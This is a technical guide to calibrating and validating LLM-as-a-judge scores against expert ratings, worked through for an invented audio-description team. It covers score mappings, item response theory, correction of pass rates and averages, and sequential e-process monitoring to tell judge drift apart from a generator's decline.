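Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, separates three goals for a mapping: getting the average right, getting individual scores right, and reproducing the spread of scores. A mapping can meet one goal and fail at another. For example, replacing every score with the experts' average gets the average exactly right but is useless for the other two goals.

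Quantile mapping ignores which judge score belongs to which expert score, so it wouldn't change if someone shuffled the experts' ratings among the descriptions at random. A linear mapping fitted to the shuffled ratings would have a slope near zero, which would show that something was wrong. But linear mapping usually produces too narrow a range of scores. In the clarity example, no mapped score can exceed 4.3. That is a fair estimate for an average description that the judge gave a 5, but the team couldn't use the mapped scores to count how many descriptions deserve a 5.

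Morandi also tested how many labels a mapping needs, using 1,700 scored chatbot answers and a simulated judge whose scores were 0.71 points too high on average. A linear mapping and a flexible one based on a neural network both brought the average to within 0.08 points of the reference, with either 100 or 1,500 labels. On individual scores, the two were about equally accurate with 100 labels. With 1,500, the flexible mapping had an average error of 0.320 and the linear one 0.359. That advantage of 0.04 points took 1,400 more labels, even though Morandi had given the simulated judge a curved error that no straight line can fit. The reference scores came from GPT-4, not people. For a team with 90 or even 360 ratings per dimension, the linear mapping is the better starting point.

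The rated descriptions also have to resemble the ones that the team will later score. Two thirds of the team's collected descriptions come from people or the older generator. If descriptions with a judge score of 4 are usually better in that mixture than among the current generator's output, a mapping fitted to the mixture will be too generous. The 40 random descriptions that the experts rate in each cycle don't have this problem, and three cycles provide 120 of them.

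### What a mapping can't repair

Suppose the judge gives an accuracy score of 4 to two descriptions of the oven clip. One has the towel's colour wrong, and the experts also give it a 4. The other swaps the woman and the boy, and the experts give it a 2. Any mapping in the table above gives both descriptions the same adjusted score, because its input is 4 in both cases.

In *Who Drifted*, Li shows how much the effect of adjusting a judge's scores varies between dimensions. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the same chatbot answers from 0 to 1 on five dimensions. Li fitted shift, linear and isotonic mappings from the cheap judge's scores to the stronger judge's on 600 answers and tested them on another 600.

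| Dimension | Cheap judge minus strong judge | Correlation | Slope of linear mapping | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.13 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 19% |
| Correctness | +0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 6% |
| Coherence | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 16% |
| Complexity | +0.16 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Verbosity | +0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 49% |

On helpfulness, the slope is close to 1. The cheap judge gives higher scores than the strong one but otherwise tracks it, so subtracting 0.13 is nearly enough. On verbosity, the cheap judge's scores explain only about 5% of the variation in the strong judge's scores (the correlation is 0.23, and 0.23² ≈ 0.05). The slope there is 0.28, so two answers that the cheap judge scores 0.75 apart are only 0.28 × 0.75 = 0.21 apart after the mapping, and most answers end up near the average.

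The last column could easily mislead a team, because the mapped verbosity scores are closer to the strong judge's but still don't distinguish verbose answers from concise ones. Mapping cut the verbosity error by almost half, far more than the helpfulness error, because most of the verbosity error was a constant offset. Li's test also uses the strong judge as the standard, so it doesn't measure how well either model agrees with people.

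Morandi suggests a slope of about 0.3 as a warning level, below which no conversion will rescue the judge. The team should look at the correlation too, since the slope also depends on how widely each side spreads its scores:

slope = correlation × (spread of expert scores / spread of judge scores)

If a judge ranked descriptions perfectly but spread its scores four times as widely as the experts do, its slope would be 0.25, and a linear mapping would correct it completely.

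Mapping a judge's scores can even make its ranking worse. A non-decreasing function never reverses the order of two descriptions, but it can turn different scores into ties. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied isotonic mappings to ten judges of summaries and question answering in *Who Judges the Judge?*. On one set of summaries, the rank correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and people's scores fell from 0.62 to 0.54, because the mapping turned many of the model's 5s into 4s. For a few weaker judges, the mapping gave every text the same score.

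*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) had a milder version of this problem. The researchers fitted isotonic mappings on 330 expert-panel scores of medical diagnoses because their three AI judges were too strict. The average difference between the judges' scores and the experts' fell to zero, but this always happens on the data used for fitting, so it isn't evidence that the mappings work on new cases. Raising every score on a scale that stops at 5 also pushed the scores of good diagnoses closer together.

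### Using more than the score

A mapping can correct more errors if it also receives other facts about the description. In the team's first example, the judge's timing scores were 0.6 too high, but only for vlogs. A single shift would fix the overall average but leave the scores wrong for both vlogs and other videos. Subtracting 0.6 from the vlog scores alone makes the scores right for both, and the correction still works if there are more vlogs next month.

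*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) combines the judge's score with the length of the response and then fits an isotonic mapping to the result, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. This improved the ranking of responses in its experiments.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* found the reverse. On two collections of chatbot answers, all six of its judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did, after allowing for other features such as formatting and tone. The team should therefore estimate the effect of length from its own ratings rather than assume its direction. The effect could be large for clarity, given how often Psychias and Gao's raters chose the longer description.

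That paper's model, Bridge, is meant for teams with few human labels. It works in three stages:

1. It finds how likely the judge is to give each score, either from token probabilities or by asking the judge the same question 50 times.
2. It condenses those probabilities into one number on a continuous scale.
3. It uses the human labels to fit a line from that number to a human quality level, z, together with four cut-off points, c₁ to c₄, that divide the human scale into five scores. It can also adjust z for features such as length.

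The chance that a person gives a score of k or lower is then:

P(human score ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(z − c_k))

Suppose the cut-offs are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, and a description has z = 1. The formula gives probabilities of about 5%, 7%, 26%, 35% and 27% for scores of 1 to 5. The expected score is 3.7, but there's roughly a one in eight chance of a 1 or 2, which might be enough reason for the team to send the description to an expert.

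The researchers fitted Bridge on 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 human labels, repeating each test with ten random samples. One dataset had 2,780 scored answers and the other had 5,000 pairwise comparisons. Averaged over the six judges, Bridge predicted human labels more accurately than the judges' raw probabilities did, and its probabilities were more reliable. It clearly beat a standard logistic regression on the scored answers and did at least as well on the comparisons. Most of the gain came from the basic version without length or other features, which helps when labels are scarce because the effects of those features are hard to estimate from 20 labels. The main risk is that the model's assumptions don't fit, for example because the judge is too harsh on one kind of video and too lenient on another, a pattern that a single line can't describe.

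### Streaming quantile matching

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, made the broadest comparison of mappings so far. They used 62,621 judgements by four models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on five datasets with human scores from 1 to 5. Their preferred method, streaming quantile matching, is the quantile mapping described above, updated after every new human label. On a five-point scale, this requires only a running count of how often the judge and people give each score.

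The table gives median results on the 30% of data held back for testing. The distance column shows how far, on average, scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The raw-score figures are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
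| Linear | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

For individual scores, using any of these mappings matters much more than which one is used. Quantile matching stands out only on the distribution of scores, which it is designed to match. The comparison may also slightly favour quantile matching, because methods that update with each label seem to be reported at their best point on the test data, while isotonic regression was fitted only once.

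None of this improved the ranking. The median rank correlation with people was 0.494 before mapping and 0.494 afterwards.

More labels brought only small improvements. Methods fitted in a single pass reduced their average error by 4.3% when they had the whole pool of labels instead of a tenth of it. For methods that update as they go, Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 100 or 200 labels worked better than five automatic stopping rules. Stopping at 200 left the error 5% to 6% above the lowest error in the run, and stopping at 100 left it about 9% above. These results are consistent with Morandi's finding that flexible mappings need more data, because a quantile mapping on five levels has only a few values to estimate, while a neural network has hundreds.

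The choice of dataset affected the results more than the choice of mapping method. No mapping worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric and a judge score of 4 means something different for each item. The team should therefore fit a separate mapping for each of its four dimensions, and would have trouble mapping scores from checks written for individual clips.

### Choosing between mapping, rubric tuning and fine-tuning

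To choose an adjustment, the team first checks whether the judge ranks descriptions well by comparing, for each dimension, the judge's correlation with the experts to the experts' correlation with each other. If the two correlations are close, a mapping is enough. A shift will do when the slope is near 1, and a linear mapping suits most other cases with 50 to 100 ratings. Bridge is worth trying with fewer ratings or when the team needs probabilities. With 100 or more ratings, quantile matching suits reports on the share of descriptions at each score.

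If the judge ranks descriptions badly, the team compares its reasons with the experts'. Rubric tuning can help when the disagreements follow a rule that someone could write down. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the rubric is already clear and the judge still gets the same cases wrong, or when the experts agree with each other but can't explain their standard. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) supports fine-tuning. Isotonic mapping was the best of its three corrections for prompted models, but even the best corrected model was well behind a fine-tuned one at predicting the distribution of people's labels.

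Fine-tuning needs far more ratings, though, and a stronger prompted judge may solve the problem sooner. Suppose the 90 tuning descriptions give the team these results:

| Dimension | Correlation with experts | What the team finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.80 | Scores are right for cooking clips and 0.6 too high for vlogs | Subtracts 0.6 for vlogs |
| Clarity | 0.72 | Scores are too high, mostly at the top of the scale | Uses the linear mapping, 0.3 + 0.8 × judge score |
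| Coverage | 0.45 | The judge penalises missing background details that describers leave out on purpose | Adds a rule and an example to the rubric |
| Accuracy | 0.25 | The judge misses swapped roles, although the rubric mentions them | Tries a stronger model and the fine-tuned judge |

The team changes the rubric or the model first and fits the mapping last, because either change can move the raw scores. If the team chooses the fine-tuned judge, it can't fit the mapping on the 360 training descriptions, because the judge was trained on their scores. The experts have to keep scoring accuracy themselves until one of the two options for it works.

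## Testing the judge and correcting the scores it gives

After choosing its judge and score mappings, the team tests them on the 90 descriptions it set aside for the final test. It runs every test separately for each dimension. Once the team knows how large the judge's errors are, it can correct a pass rate or an average score over thousands of descriptions that no expert has rated.

### Four tests on held-out ratings

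The judge's agreement with the experts means little until the team compares it with the experts' agreement with each other. *Rating Roulette* (2025) makes this comparison for MT-Bench. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.478 between people, and 0.426 between people and Qwen 3, the best of four models. Qwen 3's score looks poor on its own but is close to the score between people.

To compare the judge with the describers on equal terms, the team correlates each describer's scores with the average of the other two, then correlates the judge's scores with those same averages. Comparing the judge with the average of all three would favour the judge, because averaging more ratings removes more of each person's noise.

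A judge is worth using only if its grades come at least as close to experts' grades as those of a small group of non-experts. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared judges with expert grades on essays and biology answers, and their best judge met this standard. Meeting it doesn't make a judge a substitute for a professional describer.

Agreement can hide a consistent error, so the team also calculates the average difference between the judge and the experts at each score level. Suppose it gets these results for coverage:

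| Experts' score | Descriptions | Judge minus experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 10 | +1.3 |
| 3 | 20 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 35 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 25 | −0.2 |
| All | 90 | +0.24 |

The overall error is only 0.24, but the judge scores the worst descriptions more than a point too high. Some of this is unavoidable, since any judge that agrees imperfectly with the experts tends to score extreme cases closer to the middle. But bad descriptions will reach viewers if the team relies on the judge to stop them.

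Errors can also differ between kinds of material. In *M-GATE* (2026), which tests language models in many languages, the judges gave scores that averaged 0.21 points lower than people's. The difference was zero for languages with few resources and 0.35 points for one group of better-resourced languages. The typical error on a single text was larger, at 0.69 points.

To test repeatability, the team has the judge score every description three times with the same settings. It turns off caching so the provider can't return a stored answer. To test for length bias, the team compares the judge's error on the 30 longest descriptions with its error on the 30 shortest. It compares errors rather than scores because the longer descriptions may really be better. The team can also add a true but useless sentence to a description, such as "The kitchen has walls", which shouldn't change the accuracy score.

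The order of descriptions matters whenever a request to the judge contains more than one. The team's judge scores descriptions one at a time, so the team needs to swap the order only when comparing two generators directly.

With ninety descriptions, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.79. The true interval is probably wider because each video supplies three of the descriptions. A difference of 0.05 between two judges is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

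### Agreement, repeatability and bias in 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran tests like these on 21 general-purpose models from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three sets of paired answers in English. The right answer in MT-Bench is the one people preferred, and in JudgeBench it is the one that is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

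| Benchmark | Range of Cohen's kappa | Average gap between exact agreement and kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

On MT-Bench, kappa was between 33 and 41 points below exact agreement for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% exact agreement but a kappa of 0.51.

Chance agreement alone can't explain the 34-point gap between exact agreement (0.849) and kappa (0.51), although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. Their paper puts chance agreement at about one third, so an exact agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77 on the same items, a gap of about 8 points. However, their exact-agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to an exact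 agreement of about 67%, so the judges did much worse once ties counted. A team should calculate both measures on the same items.

A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. This is partly because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are so close that tiny differences change their order.

A highly repeatable judge can also be strongly biased. Norman and colleagues showed every pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons that the first answer won. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, which is the bias a judge would show if it picked the first answer 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Both models repeated their mistakes almost every time, so a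 repeatability test alone would have made them look excellent.

Length had almost no effect. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one prompt and one kind of comparison, and Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They also turned off the reasoning that several of the newer models normally do before answering, which may have affected any of these results.

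### Estimating rater ability and item difficulty together

Suppose one judge matches the experts on 80% of slow-paced cooking clips and another matches them on 60% of crowded, fast-cut trailers. The percentages don't show which judge is better, because the trailers are harder. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, accounts for this by estimating each judge's ability and each clip's difficulty at the same time.

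The simplest version is the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes in its work on models that grade students' answers:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A rater with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of scoring an item of difficulty 0 correctly, but a 27% chance with an item of difficulty 2. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Software looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results. This works only if the raters have enough items in common, since otherwise a weak rater with easy items looks the same as a strong rater with hard ones.

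### People and models as raters of audio description

Do and colleagues used this approach to compare people with vision-language models. They chose 10 complete YouTube videos, including film trailers, an origami lesson and a children's programme about eagles. Each video had three descriptions, one each by a volunteer, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. Three accessibility experts rated these 30 descriptions to set the reference scores. Another 25 people and 19 models then rated the same descriptions on all six dimensions, making 180 ratings each.

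A rater earned two points for matching the experts' score, one for being one level off and none for anything further away. The researchers analysed the points with the partial credit model, an extension of the Rasch model that gives every description two difficulty thresholds. The first is the ability at which a rater has a 50% chance of coming within one level of the experts' score, and the second is the ability at which a rater has a 50% chance of matching it exactly.

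The table shows some of the estimated abilities. The two averages combine the individual figures that the paper publishes.

| Rater | Accuracy | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 people, average | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 19 models, average | −0.35 | −0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.16 | −1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.16 | −2.91 |

Do and colleagues conclude that people and models matched the experts about equally well, with people slightly ahead. That is true of the best models, but the models as a group were further behind. On timing, the average gap is 0.9, which in the statistical model makes a person's odds of matching the experts exactly, rather than missing by one level, about e^0.9 = 2.5 times as high as a model's. The people also weren't a demanding comparison, since 21 of the 25 were graduate students with no experience of audio description.

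General skill with video didn't predict skill as a judge. Seven of the models had published scores on Video-MME, a test of questions about videos. GPT-4o mini had the lowest score but was the best rater of descriptions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash had the highest scores but ranked near the bottom as raters. The rank correlation between Video-MME scores and rating skill was −0.75, or −0.40 without the two Gemini models. Seven models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the result is a good reason to test a judge on the team's own material.

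The analysis also identifies erratic raters. A fit statistic near 1 means a rater's successes and failures follow the expected pattern, with more success on easier descriptions. Do and colleagues accepted values from 0.75 to 1.33. On prioritisation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a value of 4.89, so its score on one description was a poor guide to its score on the next. The human raters were generally less erratic, although one had a value of 2.56 on objectivity.

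When raters have all scored the same descriptions, an item response theory model ranks the raters in the same order as their total points. The model is more useful for showing which descriptions are hard and which raters are inconsistent. It could also help a team pick a smaller set of informative descriptions for testing future judges, as Do and colleagues suggest.

The scoring system also rewards caution. A rater that answered 4 every time would earn points whenever the experts gave 3, 4 or 5. Do and colleagues acknowledge that hedging can be mistaken for skill, so the team should include an "always 4" judge in its own comparison and check that the real judge beats it.

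### When rescaling can help and when it can't

A judge can disagree with experts because it uses the scale differently or because it responds to something other than the quality they are rating. A score mapping can correct only the difference in scale. Comparing Krippendorff's alpha with rank correlation is a quick way to tell the two causes apart, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, does this for three judges. Alpha falls if two raters use different scales, but their rank correlation doesn't, so a low alpha with a high rank correlation suggests a difference in scale. On one of the *MÖVE* metrics, alpha was 0.42 and the rank correlation was nearly the same, so different scales couldn't explain the disagreement.

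Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, developed a fuller test. They use the theory to estimate the hidden quality of each text, θ, from the scores a judge gives it:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or higher, and α is how sharply its scores respond to quality. The judge scores every text with the original prompt and with three trivial changes to it: typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β values, but θ stays the same because the text hasn't changed.

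The researchers then check whether the judge is stable before they compare it with people. One check is how much the results vary between the four prompts. Another is reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts:

reliability = variance of θ estimates / (variance of θ estimates + average uncertainty)

The checks require a reliability of at least 0.7. If a judge fails them, its agreement with people is hard to interpret, because a missing comma might change that agreement.

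Choi and colleagues presented results for seven models at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and few passed both checks. On summaries, dialogue and chatbot answers, the judges' quality estimates correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 with people's, and the researchers recommend rescaling them. On generated and edited images, the correlations were close to zero. They call this a validity gap, meaning that the judges measured something different from what people rated, and rescaling can't fix it.

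The recommendation for text is too optimistic. Rescaling can match the spread of the judge's scores to that of people's ratings, but a correlation of 0.5 still leaves three quarters of the variation in those ratings unexplained. The image result is a reason for caution about any judge that has to interpret pictures, although rating a generated image is a different task from checking a description against a video.

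Some of the instability was easy to reduce. On the dialogue task, a more detailed rubric cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity to the prompt from 0.21 to 0.12, close to the researchers' limit of 0.10. Using a five-point scale raised its reliability from 0.71 to 0.92.

### Rare failures and false alarms

A judge that passes all these tests can still produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare, as in the comparison between Netflix's benchmark and live output. If 0.1% of descriptions contain a serious error, and a judge catches all of them but also rejects 1% of the good descriptions, its precision (the share of its rejections that are correct) is only 9%.

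MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem on a larger scale. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of its judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or excessive praise. On 2,482 test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. After the company revised its system, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct (49%).

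The company made three changes:

- It ran most judges up to five times on the same text and raised a flag only if every run failed the text. The process stopped at the first pass, so most texts needed only one run.
- It chose the model separately for each kind of failure.
- It rewrote the rubrics to require clear failures. Some also required the failure to dominate the response, and others told the judge to assess the whole response instead of failing it on a single item in a checklist.

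To check that the judges hadn't become too lenient, the researchers wrote 570 examples of severe failures. The revised judges caught all of them. The smallest group had only 12 examples, so the true catch rate for that group could be as low as 73.5%.

The improvement is large enough to be convincing, but the exact figures are less certain. The researchers checked the original flags with fixed rules and some human review, but checked all the later ones by hand. They also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases they used to measure the result. The severe examples don't show how many moderate failures the new system misses, and the study can't separate the effects of the three changes.

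Repeated runs help only if the judge's errors vary between runs. If a judge rejected a random 10% of good texts on each run, three runs would all reject the same good text only 0.1% of the time. But a judge with a repeatability of 0.99 will usually repeat its mistakes, so extra runs will remove very few of them. Requiring a failure to dominate the response would also be dangerous for audio description, where one swapped role can reverse the meaning of a scene. The invented team should require clear evidence for each error but shouldn't ignore an error because it occurs only once.

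### Correcting a pass rate

The judge's mistakes also distort the pass rate the team reports. Suppose the team counts a coverage score of 3 or more as a pass, and the judge passes 80% of 2,000 new descriptions. On expert-rated descriptions, it passed 95% of the good ones and failed 70% of the bad ones.

Let t be the true pass rate. The judge passes 95% of the good descriptions and, by mistake, 30% of the bad ones:

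0.80 = 0.95 × t + 0.30 × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the general formula, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take from earlier work on medical screening tests:

t = (judged pass rate + share of bad texts caught − 1) / (share of good texts passed + share of bad texts caught − 1)

t = (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65 = 77%

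With these error rates, the judge's raw pass rate is too high when the true pass rate is below 86% and too low above that. The errors also make every improvement look smaller. If the true rate rose from 77% to 95%, the judged rate would rise only from 80% to 92%.

The uncertainty comes from the 2,000 judgments and from the expert ratings behind the two error rates. Suppose the team estimated those from 100 good and 100 bad descriptions. An approximate variance is:

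variance = [0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000 + 0.23² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.77² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100] / 0.65² = 0.0011

The standard error is the square root, 0.033, so the 95% interval is 77% ± 6.6 points, or about 70% to 84%. The raw judge score would have an interval of 80% ± 1.8 points, which is much narrower but doesn't include the best estimate. Lee and colleagues recommend a small adjustment that makes the interval more accurate when there are few ratings.

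The method becomes useless as the denominator approaches zero. At zero, the judge passes good and bad descriptions at the same rate. If the judge passed 60% of good descriptions and caught 45% of bad ones, the denominator would be 0.05, and the formula would multiply every sampling error by 20.

The formula still works if bad descriptions become more common, provided the judge recognises good and bad descriptions as reliably as before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this may not hold across different generators. Suppose a new generator also has a true pass rate of 77%, but its errors are subtler and the judge catches only 60% of them. The judge would pass 82% of its descriptions. Correcting that with the old error rates gives about 80%, which looks like an improvement of three or four points even though the true pass rate is the same. When two generators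 have similar scores, the team needs to measure the judge's error rates on both.

### Correcting an average score

A similar correction works for averages. Suppose the generator describes 2,200 new videos, and experts rate clarity for a random 200 of them. The judge scores all 2,200. Its average is 4.10 on the 2,000 unrated descriptions, and on the other 200 its scores are 0.35 higher than the experts' on average. The corrected average is:

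4.10 − 0.35 = 3.75

Any constant bias in the judge appears in both numbers and cancels out, and so does a bias that varies between descriptions, because the 200 are a random sample. The two numbers come from separate descriptions, so their variances add:

variance = (spread of judge scores)² / 2,000 + (spread of differences)² / 200

If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the differences between judge and experts have one of 0.7, the calculation is:

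variance = 0.64 / 2,000 + 0.49 / 200 = 0.00032 + 0.00245 = 0.00277

The standard error is 0.053, and the 95% interval is 3.75 ± 0.10. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the 200 expert-rated descriptions, so having the judge score another 10,000 would barely narrow the interval.

If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, their 200 ratings alone would give an interval of ± 0.12. Adding the judge's scores therefore narrows the interval to about what 290 expert ratings would give, which is useful but a much smaller gain than one might expect from 2,000 judge scores.

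Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method and named it. Its intervals are valid without any assumptions about how the predicting model works. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight, λ, for the judge:

estimate = λ × (judge average on unrated texts) + average of (expert score − λ × judge score) on rated texts

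Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, while λ = 0 uses only the experts' scores. A lower λ is better when the judge is weak. If the judge's correlation with the experts were 0.3 in the clarity example, using λ = 1 would widen the interval to ± 0.14, which is worse than having no judge. A well-chosen λ would keep it at ± 0.12.

The method needs no assumptions about the judge, but it does need several about the data:

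- The rated descriptions are a random sample of the material that the average covers.
- The ratings are independent. Two hundred descriptions of 20 videos would contain less information than descriptions of 200 videos.
- The team fixed the judge and its score mapping before looking at these ratings.
- The expert scores are the standard the team cares about, since the method can't correct a mistake that the experts share.

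### Reusing a correction on new descriptions

Teams are most likely to break the first assumption, by measuring the judge's error once and continuing to subtract it. In the coverage results at the start of this section, the judge's average error was 0.24 when 10 of the 90 descriptions deserved a 1 or 2. If the generator got worse and the four groups in that table contained 30, 20, 25 and 15 descriptions, the judge's average error would rise to 0.54, even with the same error at each level. Subtracting the old 0.24 would leave the corrected average 0.30 too high and hide part of the decline.

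*Causal Judge Evaluation* tests what happens when one generator's correction is applied to another. The test used 4,961 chatbot prompts and five versions of a generator, including one made deliberately unhelpful. Without correction, the 95% intervals around the judge's averages contained the true value in none of 50 runs. When the scores were corrected and the intervals accounted for the correction's uncertainty, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

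The researchers fitted the correction on the base generator and then checked it on the others. For each one, they took a small sample of reference scores, subtracted the corrected judge scores and tested whether the average difference was zero. Three generators passed, but the unhelpful one failed, with reference scores averaging 0.31 below the corrected judge scores. When a generator fails, the researchers recommend fitting a new correction or not reporting an absolute score.

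This check is cheap and worth adopting, but it will be harder for the team than the experiment suggests. GPT-5 provided the reference scores, so the results show how well a cheap judge can replace a stronger model, not how well it can replace people. A deliberately unhelpful generator is also unusually easy to detect. With 40 expert ratings and differences that have a standard deviation of 0.7, the team's 95% interval would be ± 0.22, so a real change of 0.15 could easily go unnoticed. Narrowing the interval to ± 0.10 would take about 190 ratings.

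## Detecting drift and finding its source

A score mapping or correction works only while the judge keeps making the same errors the team measured. If the judge's average timing score falls from 4.12 to 4.00, the team can't tell from that number alone whether the narration got worse or the judge got stricter. If the team guesses wrong, it may withdraw a generator that was working well or blame the judge for a real decline in the narration.

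The anchor set can reveal changes in the judge but not in the generator or the kinds of video, because its descriptions and expert ratings never change. If the judge's scores on this set move by more than their normal variation between runs, the judge has changed. It is hard to decide how much movement is enough, especially if the team checks often, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

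### How Li's method works

Li runs two monitors side by side. The main monitor follows new texts and raises an alarm when their quality seems to fall. A cheap judge scores every text, and a stronger judge scores a sample. The anchor monitor follows the stronger judge by having the current judge rescore a randomly chosen anchor after every few new texts.

With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the program calculates a gap for each anchor:

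rescaled gap = (judge score − expert score + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means the judge and the experts agree, and a higher value means the judge was more generous than the experts. The program compares each gap with a baseline, the original judge's average rescaled gap over the whole anchor set. A judge that was always slightly generous therefore doesn't cause an alarm.

The evidence of a change starts at 1. To test whether the judge has become more lenient, the program multiplies the evidence after each anchor by:

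multiplier = 1 + bet × (rescaled gap − baseline)

A separate calculation reverses the subtraction to test whether the judge has become harsher. The bet controls how strongly one anchor affects the evidence, and the program must set it before reading the anchor's new score.

Suppose the experts gave an anchor 0.50 and the judge now gives it 0.75. The rescaled gap is (0.75 − 0.50 + 1) / 2 = 0.625. With a baseline of 0.52 and a bet of 1, the multiplier is 1 + (0.625 − 0.52) = 1.105. One anchor like this means very little. If every anchor had the same gap, the evidence would be 2.7 after ten anchors and would first pass the alarm threshold of 100 after 47, when it would reach 109.

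Real gaps vary, and an anchor with a rescaled gap of 0.42 would multiply the evidence by 0.90. A larger bet speeds up detection but makes the evidence fall further after a gap like this. With a bet of 1.9, close to the maximum allowed here, the evidence would pass the threshold after 26 anchors if every gap were 0.625. Li's program sets each bet from the size and consistency of the earlier gaps.

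The threshold depends on the number of dimensions and on the chance of a false alarm that the team accepts:

threshold = 2 × number of dimensions / accepted chance of a false alarm

The factor of 2 covers both directions, harsher and more lenient. With five dimensions and a 10% chance, the threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.1 = 100. The invented team has four dimensions, so its threshold would be 80.

### Why the team can check this evidence at every step

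An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. Twenty independent tests have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests on overlapping data are less independent, but a monitor that tests after every new score runs hundreds of them.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026) measured this effect on 200 simulated streams of up to 3,000 results, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every result. The interval contained the true value at every step in only 53.5% of the streams. Intervals built with the multiplying method did so in 99.5% of the streams, but they were wider.

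The multiplying evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the judge hasn't changed, the average rescaled gap equals the baseline, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever the bet. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 100 would end up with more than 1 on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. The limit holds however long the gambler plays, so the team can check after every anchor and stop at any time.

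Statisticians call evidence with this property an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses e-processes to test language models, gives the general rule that an alarm set at 1/α has at most an α chance of being a false alarm, at any round. Li's program tracks ten e-processes, one for each direction on each of five dimensions. Each has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, which gives the 10% total.

### From two alarms to a verdict

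A harsher judge lowers the scores of new texts as well as anchors, so it can set off both monitors, and the main one may react first. Li's rule therefore waits for a fixed number of texts, the guard window, before it blames the generator. It returns one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchor monitor has raised an alarm, either on its own or no later than the end of the guard window after a main alarm.
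- **System:** the main monitor has raised an alarm and the guard window has passed without an anchor alarm. "System" is Li's term for the product under evaluation, here the generator.

Suppose the judge becomes harsher, and the main monitor raises an alarm at text 600 and the anchor monitor at text 850. With a guard window of 300 texts, the verdict is "judge", which is correct. With a window of 50, the verdict would be "system", because the window would end before the anchor monitor raises its alarm.

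A longer window delays detection of a real decline but doesn't make false anchor alarms more likely. If the judge and the generator both change, the verdict is "judge", because a changed judge's scores aren't reliable evidence about the generator. A real decline can therefore go unreported until the team has dealt with the judge.

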